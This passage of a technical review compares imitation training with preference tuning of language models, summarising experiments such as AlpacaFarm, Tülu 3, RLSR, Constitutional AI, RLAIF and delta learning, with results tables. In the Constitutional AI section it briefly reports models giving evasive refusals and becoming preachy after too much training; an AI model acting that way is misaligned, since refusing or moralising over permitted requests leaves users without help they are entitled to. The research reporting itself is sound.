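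Their explanation also implies that some of the benefit doesn't depend on comparisons. A developer who has only demonstrations can train a separate judge to distinguish them from the model's own answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores from that judge. Unlike the linear form of SPIN, this could exploit judging being simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods did better than plain imitation, so part of RLHF's benefit may come from training a judge, regardless of the data used.

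## Experiments that compare the two routes directly

If a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, preference tuning should beat imitation when both have the same resources. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment couldn't test this, because its rankings covered many more customer prompts than its demonstrations did. Later experiments are better tests, though most of them also changed something besides the training method.

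### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison of imitation with preference tuning holds five things fixed:

- The base model. When Sharma and colleagues put two base models of about the same size through the same preference tuning, Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% and Llama 7B only 45.0%. Few training methods make that much difference.
- The prompts. A model that has trained on requests like those in the test has an advantage under either method.
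- The strength of the source. Whoever writes the demonstrations should be about as capable as whoever makes the comparisons. Test scores are only a rough guide to this. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that when several teachers answered identical prompts, the strongest teacher produced the weakest student.
- The data budget. Researchers can match the number of examples or the amount of money spent, and the choice can decide the winner, since a labeller's verdict may cost a hundred times as much as a model's.
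- The judge. It shouldn't favour one side, for instance because it also supplied the training preferences or because it likes long answers.

A fair comparison also requires tuning settings such as the learning rate with equal care for both methods. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisits four published comparisons of imitation with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on text the student has generated. Tuning the imitation baselines separately raised their results by 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points. A five-point lead over imitation may therefore be due only to a poorly tuned baseline.

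### Answers or verdicts from the same model

In 2023, developers of open models often trained a base model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then applied DPO with GPT-4's preferences. The second step helped a lot, but GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the answers instead of judging them.

They used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. Each base model went through three kinds of training:

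1. It imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. It imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then went through DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the critic.
3. It imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The researchers used only 10% of the prompts for the imitation step before DPO because more demonstrations had improved the results very little. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model being trained, which worked better than pairing two of the model's own answers.

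Training with GPT-4's feedback usually raised the win rate against text-davinci-003 by more than 10 points compared with imitating GPT-3.5. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 without feedback matched or beat training with its feedback for every base model. On Mistral 7B, DPO with GPT-4's feedback gained 14.4 points, while imitating GPT-4 gained roughly 20.

The researchers then used GPT-4 both to write example answers and to give feedback. A model trained on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts and GPT-4's feedback on the rest did little or no better than one trained on GPT-4's answers to all of them. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 in both roles. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had therefore come from introducing a stronger model, and training on that model's answers could have helped at least as much.

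One likely reason is that written answers give the student more information. A verdict on two answers conveys at most one bit, while an answer written by GPT-4 gives the student hundreds of tokens to imitate. Sharma and colleagues also point to their simulation, in which the weak student produced few good answers for preference tuning to reinforce.

The simulation pairs two of the student's answers, whereas each pair in the experiment included one from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it compared its own answer with a much weaker model's. It presumably picked its own most of the time, in which case its choices added little information beyond the answers themselves.

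Poor answers in the pairs also cannot explain why Llama 7B gained so little. The base model mattered far more than whose answers the critic had compared. When the researchers trained Llama on preferences between Mistral's answers, its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, while Mistral still reached 68.5% with preferences between Llama's answers.

GPT-4 was also the evaluator, and it judged the training pairs and the final test with the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues chose this so that training would aim at exactly what the test measured. That should favour preference tuning, so it is more striking that imitation did just as well. But GPT-4 had also written the answers that the winning models imitated, and a judge may favour its own style. The runs with Claude have the same problem, because Claude was teacher, critic and evaluator. The win rates are also not corrected for length.

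The researchers also tried three learning rates for imitation but only one for DPO, which slightly weakens the result. When they replaced DPO with PPO on Mistral 7B, feedback gained at most 3.4 points. They attribute this partly to their limited computing budget, so their results may understate what full reinforcement learning can do. *Ministral 3*, a 2026 report on models of that name, says that a version of DPO did better than both imitation and ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs. In this version, a reward model ranks fresh pairs of answers from the current model.

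Feedback can also add a lot after imitation of a strong teacher. In the Magpie experiments, a base model that had imitated a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doubled its win rate after DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model. The main lesson from the ShareGPT experiments is therefore that a gain from a GPT-4 critic over a GPT-3.5 teacher doesn't show that training on comparisons works better than training on answers.

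### Human comparisons against more demonstrations

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback because people, unlike GPT-4, often can't or won't write an answer about as good as any they would prefer. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the best-controlled test with human comparisons in *AlpacaFarm*. They built a cheap simulator of human feedback and checked it by running the same methods with feedback from real people.

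AlpacaFarm started with LLaMA 7B and tuned it on 10,000 of Alpaca's demonstrations, which text-davinci-003 had written. The tuned model then wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better one. These comparisons cost about $3,000. The researchers trained a reward model on the crowdworkers' choices, then used it with methods such as PPO on 20,000 more instructions that had no human comparisons. Finally, crowdworkers compared each finished model's answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 new instructions.

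| Training of LLaMA 7B | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then imitation of the answers people preferred | 37.9% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then imitation of the answers the reward model scored highest | 45.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, with the reward model choosing the best of 1,024 answers to each test instruction | 50.7% |
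| 10,000 demonstrations, then PPO | 55.1% |

Apart from the untuned model's, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

Demonstrations account for most of the improvement over the base model, 37.8 points out of 48.6. But adding another 42,000 demonstrations didn't help, while PPO with human comparisons added 10.8 points. The larger set of demonstrations also covered the instructions used for the comparisons and PPO, so extra instructions can't explain PPO's lead.

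AlpacaFarm shows that human comparisons can add more than further answers from the same teacher, but it didn't test them against answers from a stronger teacher. A model that imitated text-davinci-003 perfectly would win 50% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. The model trained with PPO won more than that, which more demonstrations from text-davinci-003 could not be expected to achieve. Better demonstrations might have achieved it too, since Wang, Ivison and colleagues got a much higher win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, by replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's.

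The table also shows that the win rate depends heavily on how a developer uses the comparisons. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowered the win rate by 6.4 points, while fitting a reward model to the same 10,000 human comparisons and running PPO raised it by 10.8 points. The preferred answers were only the better of two samples from a small model, drawn with more randomness than in the final test, and were probably worse than the demonstrations the model had already learned from.

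*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a similar failure on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences judged by a language model. Models that imitated the preferred answers scored below 3% on AlpacaEval, while those trained with DPO on the same data scored about 5% to 17%. The paper argues that UltraFeedback's preferred answers make poor demonstrations because the dataset was built for preference learning. Neither experiment shows that imitation is worse in general, because a team that wanted demonstrations would normally get them from a stronger source.

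Length is a bigger concern for the 55.1% win rate. The model tuned on 10,000 demonstrations wrote answers averaging 278 characters, while PPO's averaged 637. (The paper gives the 637 in tokens, but answers were limited to 300 tokens, so it presumably means characters.) In one example, a list of five causes of stress became a list with an explanation of each. Many people would find the longer answer more useful, but the crowdworkers also tended to prefer longer answers, so the win rate doesn't show how much the content improved.

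They even preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no such limit, its win rate was 89%, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

Finally, Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced the human verdicts with GPT-4's and had people judge the resulting model. PPO trained on GPT-4's verdicts reached 50%, compared with 55% when trained on human verdicts and 44% for demonstrations alone. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Human verdicts may have had an advantage because people also judged the final test, and the standard errors are large enough that the five-point gap could partly be chance.

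### Adding comparisons to a large set of demonstrations

AlpacaFarm's demonstrations were short and came from an older model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report results after each stage of a much stronger recipe, applied to Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes. The models were first trained to imitate answers to about 939,000 prompts. They were then trained with DPO on several hundred thousand synthetic preference pairs, which included answers from the instruction-tuned Tülu model and from other models. The last stage used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program had checked and found correct, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

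| Model size | Test | After imitation | After DPO | After checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8 billion | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 70 billion | AlpacaEval | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 70 billion | IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 405 billion | AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| 405 billion | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

DPO added 19 to 23 points on AlpacaEval at every model size. These scores are length-corrected win rates, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the rise. On IFEval, DPO added 8.3 points for the smallest model but only 0.5 and 2.6 for the larger ones. Preference tuning thus greatly increased how often a judge preferred the model's answers, but usually did much less to improve how exactly the model followed instructions.

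Even the 8.3 points may not all come from comparisons. The DPO stage introduced up to 65,530 prompts, absent from the imitation stage, that combined ordinary instructions with constraints like those in IFEval. Imitating good answers to these prompts might have helped as much. More generally, each stage adds data and training to the one before, so the table shows what DPO contributed to this recipe but not what the same effort spent on demonstrations would have achieved.

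The mixture of demonstrations also affects how much DPO can improve a model. Tülu 3's demonstrations covered mathematics, coding, safety and many other skills, and its smallest model scored 12.4% on AlpacaEval after imitation. Magpie had reached 25.1% with an earlier Llama model of the same size by imitating only chat examples. So perhaps half of the 21 points that DPO added to the smallest Tülu model could have come from demonstrations better suited to the test. But DPO also greatly improved the Magpie model, so weak demonstrations are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

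The average score on six safety tests moved in the opposite direction, which a win rate on ordinary requests would not show. During DPO, the average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model, from 94.4 to 89.0 for the middle one, and from 87.7 to 85.5 for the largest.

### Reinforcement learning without comparisons

Preference tuning usually differs from imitation in both its data and its training method. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) separate these two differences by running reinforcement learning on demonstrations alone.

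For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. An embedding model converts each of them into a vector that represents its meaning, and does the same for the demonstration. The reward for an answer $y$ is the cosine similarity of its vector $E(y)$ to the demonstration's vector $E(y^*)$:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

The reward is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the demonstration explains the moon landing with a rocket story, imitation pushes the model towards those exact words. Under this reward, a different rocket story should score nearly as well because its meaning is similar. An answer loses 1 point if it repeats a long passage.

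The researchers compared this method with ordinary imitation on two sets of 100,000 demonstrations, called Tülu and Infinity, and three base models. They tried a small embedding model and a large one with eight billion parameters. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Base model and demonstrations | Imitation | RLSR, small embedding model | RLSR, large embedding model | Imitation, then RLSR with the large one |
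|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

With the large embedding model, RLSR beat imitation in five of the six cases, and combining the two beat imitation in all six. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, RLSR beat imitation in all six cases with either embedding model, on both the creative writing score and the style-corrected score. The largest differences were for Qwen 2.5 32B with Infinity, where RLSR with the large embedding model scored 6.9 in creative writing, compared with 2.4 for imitation, and 4.7 on the style-corrected score, compared with 3.0. Most of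 the other scores were below 3, so the models being compared nearly always lose on this test.

Unusually, correcting for length favors RLSR, because it often produced shorter answers than imitation. For Qwen 2.5 32B with Tülu data, imitation led 10.9% to 10.4% before the correction, and RLSR led by six points after it.

Wang, Wong and Belkin also compared RLSR with imitation on 18 standard benchmarks. By their count, with the small embedding model, RLSR did better for Llama on 12 benchmarks with Tülu data and 16 with Infinity. For the smaller Qwen model, it did better on 14 with either dataset. For the larger Qwen model, it did better on 13 with Tülu and 9 with Infinity, and these counts rose to 15 and 12 with the large embedding model.

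Some of RLSR's wins mean only that it preserved abilities that imitation damaged. Llama scored 65.4 on MMLU before any tuning, 57.0 after imitating the Tülu data and 65.0 after RLSR. Untuned Llama beat its imitation-tuned version on nine of the 18 benchmarks.

RLSR raised Llama's IFEval score from 18.0 to at most 20.6, while imitating the Tülu data raised it to 58.4. An answer that leaves out a required keyword can still mean nearly the same as the demonstration, so the reward may hardly change. The Qwen models did much better, perhaps because they were already better at following such constraints before tuning.

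The experiment suggests that some of the benefit often credited to preferences comes from training a model on its own scored answers. This fits the proposal of Swamy and colleagues that a judge built from demonstrations could beat plain imitation. But the imitation baseline could probably have been stronger. The researchers used the same learning rate for imitation on every model but adjusted RLSR's to the model family. Several of RLSR's leads are no larger than the 1.3 to 6.9 points that better tuning added to imitation elsewhere. RLSR also needs eight generated answers per prompt and gets extra information from the embedding model.

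### Equal budgets

A developer who can afford a fixed number of new examples has to decide how to split them between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested different splits in more than 1,000 training runs. They trained Llama and Qwen base models on between 100 and 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples, and the rest were comparisons for DPO. For each task, the demonstrations and comparisons were either both human or both synthetic.

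Training on demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more examples, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons did better, and the best mixtures were often mostly comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, however, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

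Training on comparisons alone worked badly. The researchers read 50 answers to school mathematics problems and found that the base model often gave just a word or phrase, without the steps they wanted. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it reasoned in steps more often but still didn't follow the required format or become much more accurate. Spending a tenth of the budget on demonstrations fixed the format and greatly improved accuracy. The base model had rarely produced the right kind of answer, so without demonstrations DPO had few such answers to reinforce.

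In this experiment, equal numbers of examples reasonably approximate equal costs. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human comparison, and their own synthetic demonstrations and comparisons cost $0.0023 and $0.0011 each. Comparisons remained the better use of larger budgets under most of the cost ratios they tried. This is the clearest evidence that comparisons can add more than further demonstrations, though it covers only models of up to eight billion parameters, trained on one task at a time. Reddit users wrote the demonstration summaries for their own posts, so better demonstrations might have reduced the gap.

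Human comparisons cost far more than synthetic ones, so comparing the two sources at equal numbers is very different from comparing them at equal cost. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic*, put the price of a human comparison at $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at one or two cents. With $400, a developer can buy 307 human comparisons or, for helpfulness, about 39,000 synthetic ones. They trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters to imitate the preferred answers and then applied DPO, so the experiment compares sources of preference data, not the two training methods.

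At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. When the researchers spent $13,000 on human data for helpfulness, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not for Olmo 3 7B. Human data never matched synthetic data on summarisation, where Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

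The judge was a language model, and two of the researchers checked its choices on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, its choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the model's figures were 78% and 66%, and the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The synthetic data was cheap partly because small models wrote and judged it, which may also explain why adding more soon stopped helping.

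The choice of human data also mattered. Among the human datasets, HelpSteer3 gave the best results on helpfulness. Its annotators had compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines. SHP inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it scored below their untuned base models. LIMA had successfully used upvotes to select a few hundred answers, so votes seem more useful for finding good demonstrations than for deciding which of two comments is better.

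### The results side by side

| Study | Held fixed | What differed | Which did better, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Base model, prompts, GPT-4 as source and judge | GPT-4 wrote answers or gave verdicts | Imitating GPT-4 matched or beat its feedback; on Mistral 7B the gains were about 20 and 14.4 points |
| Dubois, Li and colleagues | Base model, pool of instructions, human judges | 42,000 more demonstrations, or 10,000 human comparisons with PPO | PPO, 55.1% to 40.7% |
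| Dubois, Li and colleagues | Base model, human comparisons, human judges | Imitation of preferred answers, or a reward model with PPO | PPO, 55.1% to 37.9% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Preference data | Imitation of preferred answers, or DPO | DPO, about 5–17% to under 3% on AlpacaEval |
| Lambert, Morrison and colleagues | Base model and demonstrations | DPO added, with further data | DPO added 19–23 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5–8.3 on IFEval |
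| Wang, Wong and Belkin | Base model and demonstrations | Imitation, or reinforcement learning towards the demonstrations | With the large embedding model, RLSR led by 3–9 points on AlpacaEval in five cases and trailed by 4 in one |
| Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter | Base model and number of examples | Share of demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations alone below 1,000 examples; mixtures above that, often mostly comparisons |
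| Banerjee and colleagues | Base model, training method and money spent | Human or synthetic preference data | Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every shared budget, up to $1,000 |

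## Preference tuning without human raters

Preference tuning needs a label for which of two answers is better, but neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the DPO loss requires a person to provide it. Developers have replaced human raters with models that apply written principles, models that simply pick the better answer, and pairs built so that one answer is very likely better. When a program can check an answer, developers don't need pairs. All of these methods still depend on human judgement at some point.

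### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without using human labels of harm. They instead wrote two sets of 16 principles, one for revising answers and one for comparing them.

The first stage trains a model by imitation. A helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then tells the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the idea. The program repeats this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The researchers then tune a base model on the revised answers and on ordinary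 helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

In the second stage, the tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a critic receives them as options A and B, along with one of the principles. The critic's probabilities for the two letters become the label. If they are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the reward model learns to predict a 70% chance that A is better. These graded labels worked much better than treating every verdict as certain. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

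Constitutional AI replaced human raters for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. The critic was a base model with a few example comparisons in its prompt, so its judgments of harm used no labellers' ratings. But the reward model trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness as well as 182,831 of the critic's comparisons of harm, and the model that wrote and revised the first answers had already been trained with RLHF.

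Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. However, the labellers who made the older comparisons had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, the researchers told crowdworkers to choose between equally harmless answers by preferring one that explained its objections. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, so the result doesn't show that the critic judged harm better than people do. It does show a practical advantage of principles, since a developer can rewrite a sentence and rerun the critic, whereas new instructions to labellers require new labels.

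After too much training, the models became preachy and added stock phrases assuring users that they were valued, so the researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. By the strict definition, this is human feedback, because people read the models' answers and changed the training in response.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

A cleaner comparison keeps the pairs of answers the same and changes only who labels them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took existing datasets in which people had compared two answers, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. This model had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. Language models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human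 labels and one on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model and had people judge the results.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against instruction tuning only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against instruction tuning only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The small differences between human and AI feedback are not statistically significant. Both kinds of feedback made answers longer, but answers from either still beat those from instruction tuning after a correction for length. For prompts that invite harm, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% with neither. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

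PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the model it helped to train, so some of the gain could have come from introducing a stronger model, as in the experiments with a GPT-4 critic. The researchers therefore repeated the summarisation test with a labeller of the same size as the student, and people still preferred the result to instruction tuning alone 68% of the time. For helpful dialogue they went further and used the starting model as its own judge. It rated each answer $y$ from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

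$$s(y \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

The rescaled score served directly as the reward, with no separate reward model. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by training on the scores it gives its own answers, which is what we would expect if good answers are easier to recognise than to write.

Human ratings had a small influence on the AI labels. For each task, the researchers chose the labelling prompt whose labels best matched human ratings on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so they needed human comparisons first.

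Later work mostly supports using models as labellers, with reservations about how closely they agree with people. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared a small GPT-5 model's verdicts with those of human annotators on answers to engineering questions. The model agreed with individual annotators 62% to 78% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69.3% of the time on average. Such percentages can overstate a judge's reliability. In one case, the model and an annotator agreed on 72.5% of pairs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23. These figures imply that the two would have agreed on about 64% of pairs by chance, given how often each chose each side.

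Even with equal agreement, AI and human labels also aren't interchangeable, because every label from one model may share the same bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that such biases can distort what the trained model learns. It also describes a method for combining many AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees about recovering people's preferences.

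### Pairs that nobody judges

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) also removed the judge. One model writes the preferred answer to each prompt, and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. Nobody checks which answer in each pair is better; the method only needs the larger model to be better on average.

The researchers tested this on the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its imitation stage. They kept Tülu 3's prompts for preference tuning but replaced the answers:

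| DPO data | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 | 80.4 |

The original pairs contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and judging them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Training on pairs from two small Qwen models, with no judge, worked just as well on average. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was useful as the source of preferred answers, although its own average score was 11 points below the student's. When GPT-4o judged the pairs from the two larger Qwen models in the table, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its judgments gave an average score of 62.9.

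In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed all answers from models about as strong as Llama 3 or stronger from a standard preference dataset, leaving only those from weaker models. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

A toy experiment shows that DPO on such pairs can push a model far past the preferred answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings, but nothing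 in the pairs set a limit. This effect is useful if the larger model's answers are better reasoned, but it is a problem if they also differ in some unwanted way.

### Why a difference can teach more than the better answer

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their result for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Suppose the cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ for the student, $\alpha_c = 0.6$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r = 0.4$ for the worse one. The student then classifies about 80% of points correctly, the better teacher about 70% and the worse one about 63%.

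If the student imitates the better teacher for long enough, its accuracy falls towards 70%. Preference training instead raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so their shared mistakes do no harm. With the simple loss used in the proof, the average update points in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

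where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors. The component of $v$ along the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r = 0.2$, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. A small step in this direction improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's unit-length vector that is perpendicular to the truth, and $e_v$ is the same part of $v$. The first term is the useful signal, here $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. The second term does harm only if the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's errors. In high-dimensional space, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero. But if training goes on too long, the student also picks up errors from the difference between the teachers.

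Language models are far more complicated, and a real student's errors may well be related to its teachers', since they all learned from similar text. But experiments with 21 pairings of Qwen models fit the general idea. The student's performance improved as the gap in quality between the two answers grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model with one nearly as good made the student worse. In those runs DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Both were much better than the student's own, so the student was probably learning to avoid good answers.

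In the same experiments, DPO with preferred answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model helped Tülu 3 more than imitating a 72-billion-parameter one. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues had found that imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as training on its feedback. Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues' models had imitated few or no demonstrations before the comparison, whereas Tülu 3 had already learned from nearly a million, some of them written by GPT-4o.

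### The tests on Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning for Olmo 3, with Qwen3-32B writing the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* reports a direct comparison that started from a seven-billion-parameter model already trained by imitation to reason at length before answering. Ai2 trained one copy further to imitate Qwen3-32B's answers and another with DPO on the pairs. The table gives the average of ten tests and four of the individual scores. AIME is the school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

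| Model | Average | MMLU | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 88.8 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 55.8 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, starting point | 70.3 | 76.1 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After imitating Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.5 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, including IFEval, which it lowered more than imitation did. Using rejected answers from a very weak model therefore turned an average loss of almost six points into an average gain of 2.6.

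This result is more surprising than the earlier ones because Qwen3-32B beat the student on every test. The Olmo team suspects that Qwen3-32B's answers were still worse than the demonstrations the student had already learned from. Switching to another model's way of reasoning may also have been disruptive, or different training settings might have reduced the damage. The experiment shows that this student no longer benefited from imitating this teacher, but it doesn't rule out that other demonstrations could have helped.

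A better score before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a better one afterwards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with different versions of the imitation loss. For one base model, the version with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score after it. Ai2 therefore gave the same reinforcement learning to Olmo 3 with and without DPO:

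| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Average of ten tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| Imitation, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Imitation, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| Imitation, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 |

The model trained with DPO scored higher on eight of the ten tests and very slightly lower on the other two, including IFEval. These figures come from single runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

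For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning, the team also compared delta learning with pairs judged by GPT models:

| DPO data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| Ai2's previous data, judged by GPT-4o | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Answers from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
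| Delta learning, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-4.1's pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

A better judge and better writers did not raise the average at first, probably because nearly all the answers were good and the pairs contained little contrast. Adding bad answers helped. Using both kinds of pair worked best, though about two thirds of the final improvement in the average came from one reasoning test. On AlpacaEval, every method that used newer answers roughly doubled the score without new human ratings. AlpacaEval's judge may share some preferences with GPT-4.1, but that wouldn't explain why delta learning did almost as well with no judge.

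Larger models also tend to write longer answers. In a fifth of the delta-learning pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the pairs for ordinary conversation.

### Rewards from rules and rubrics

Reinforcement learning doesn't need pairs if something else can score each answer. For requests with checkable constraints, Olmo 3's reward is 1 if the answer satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

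$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing in fewer than 50 words that uses the word "rocket". If only one of eight answers meets both constraints, it gets $7/8$ and becomes more probable, while the others get $-1/8$. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

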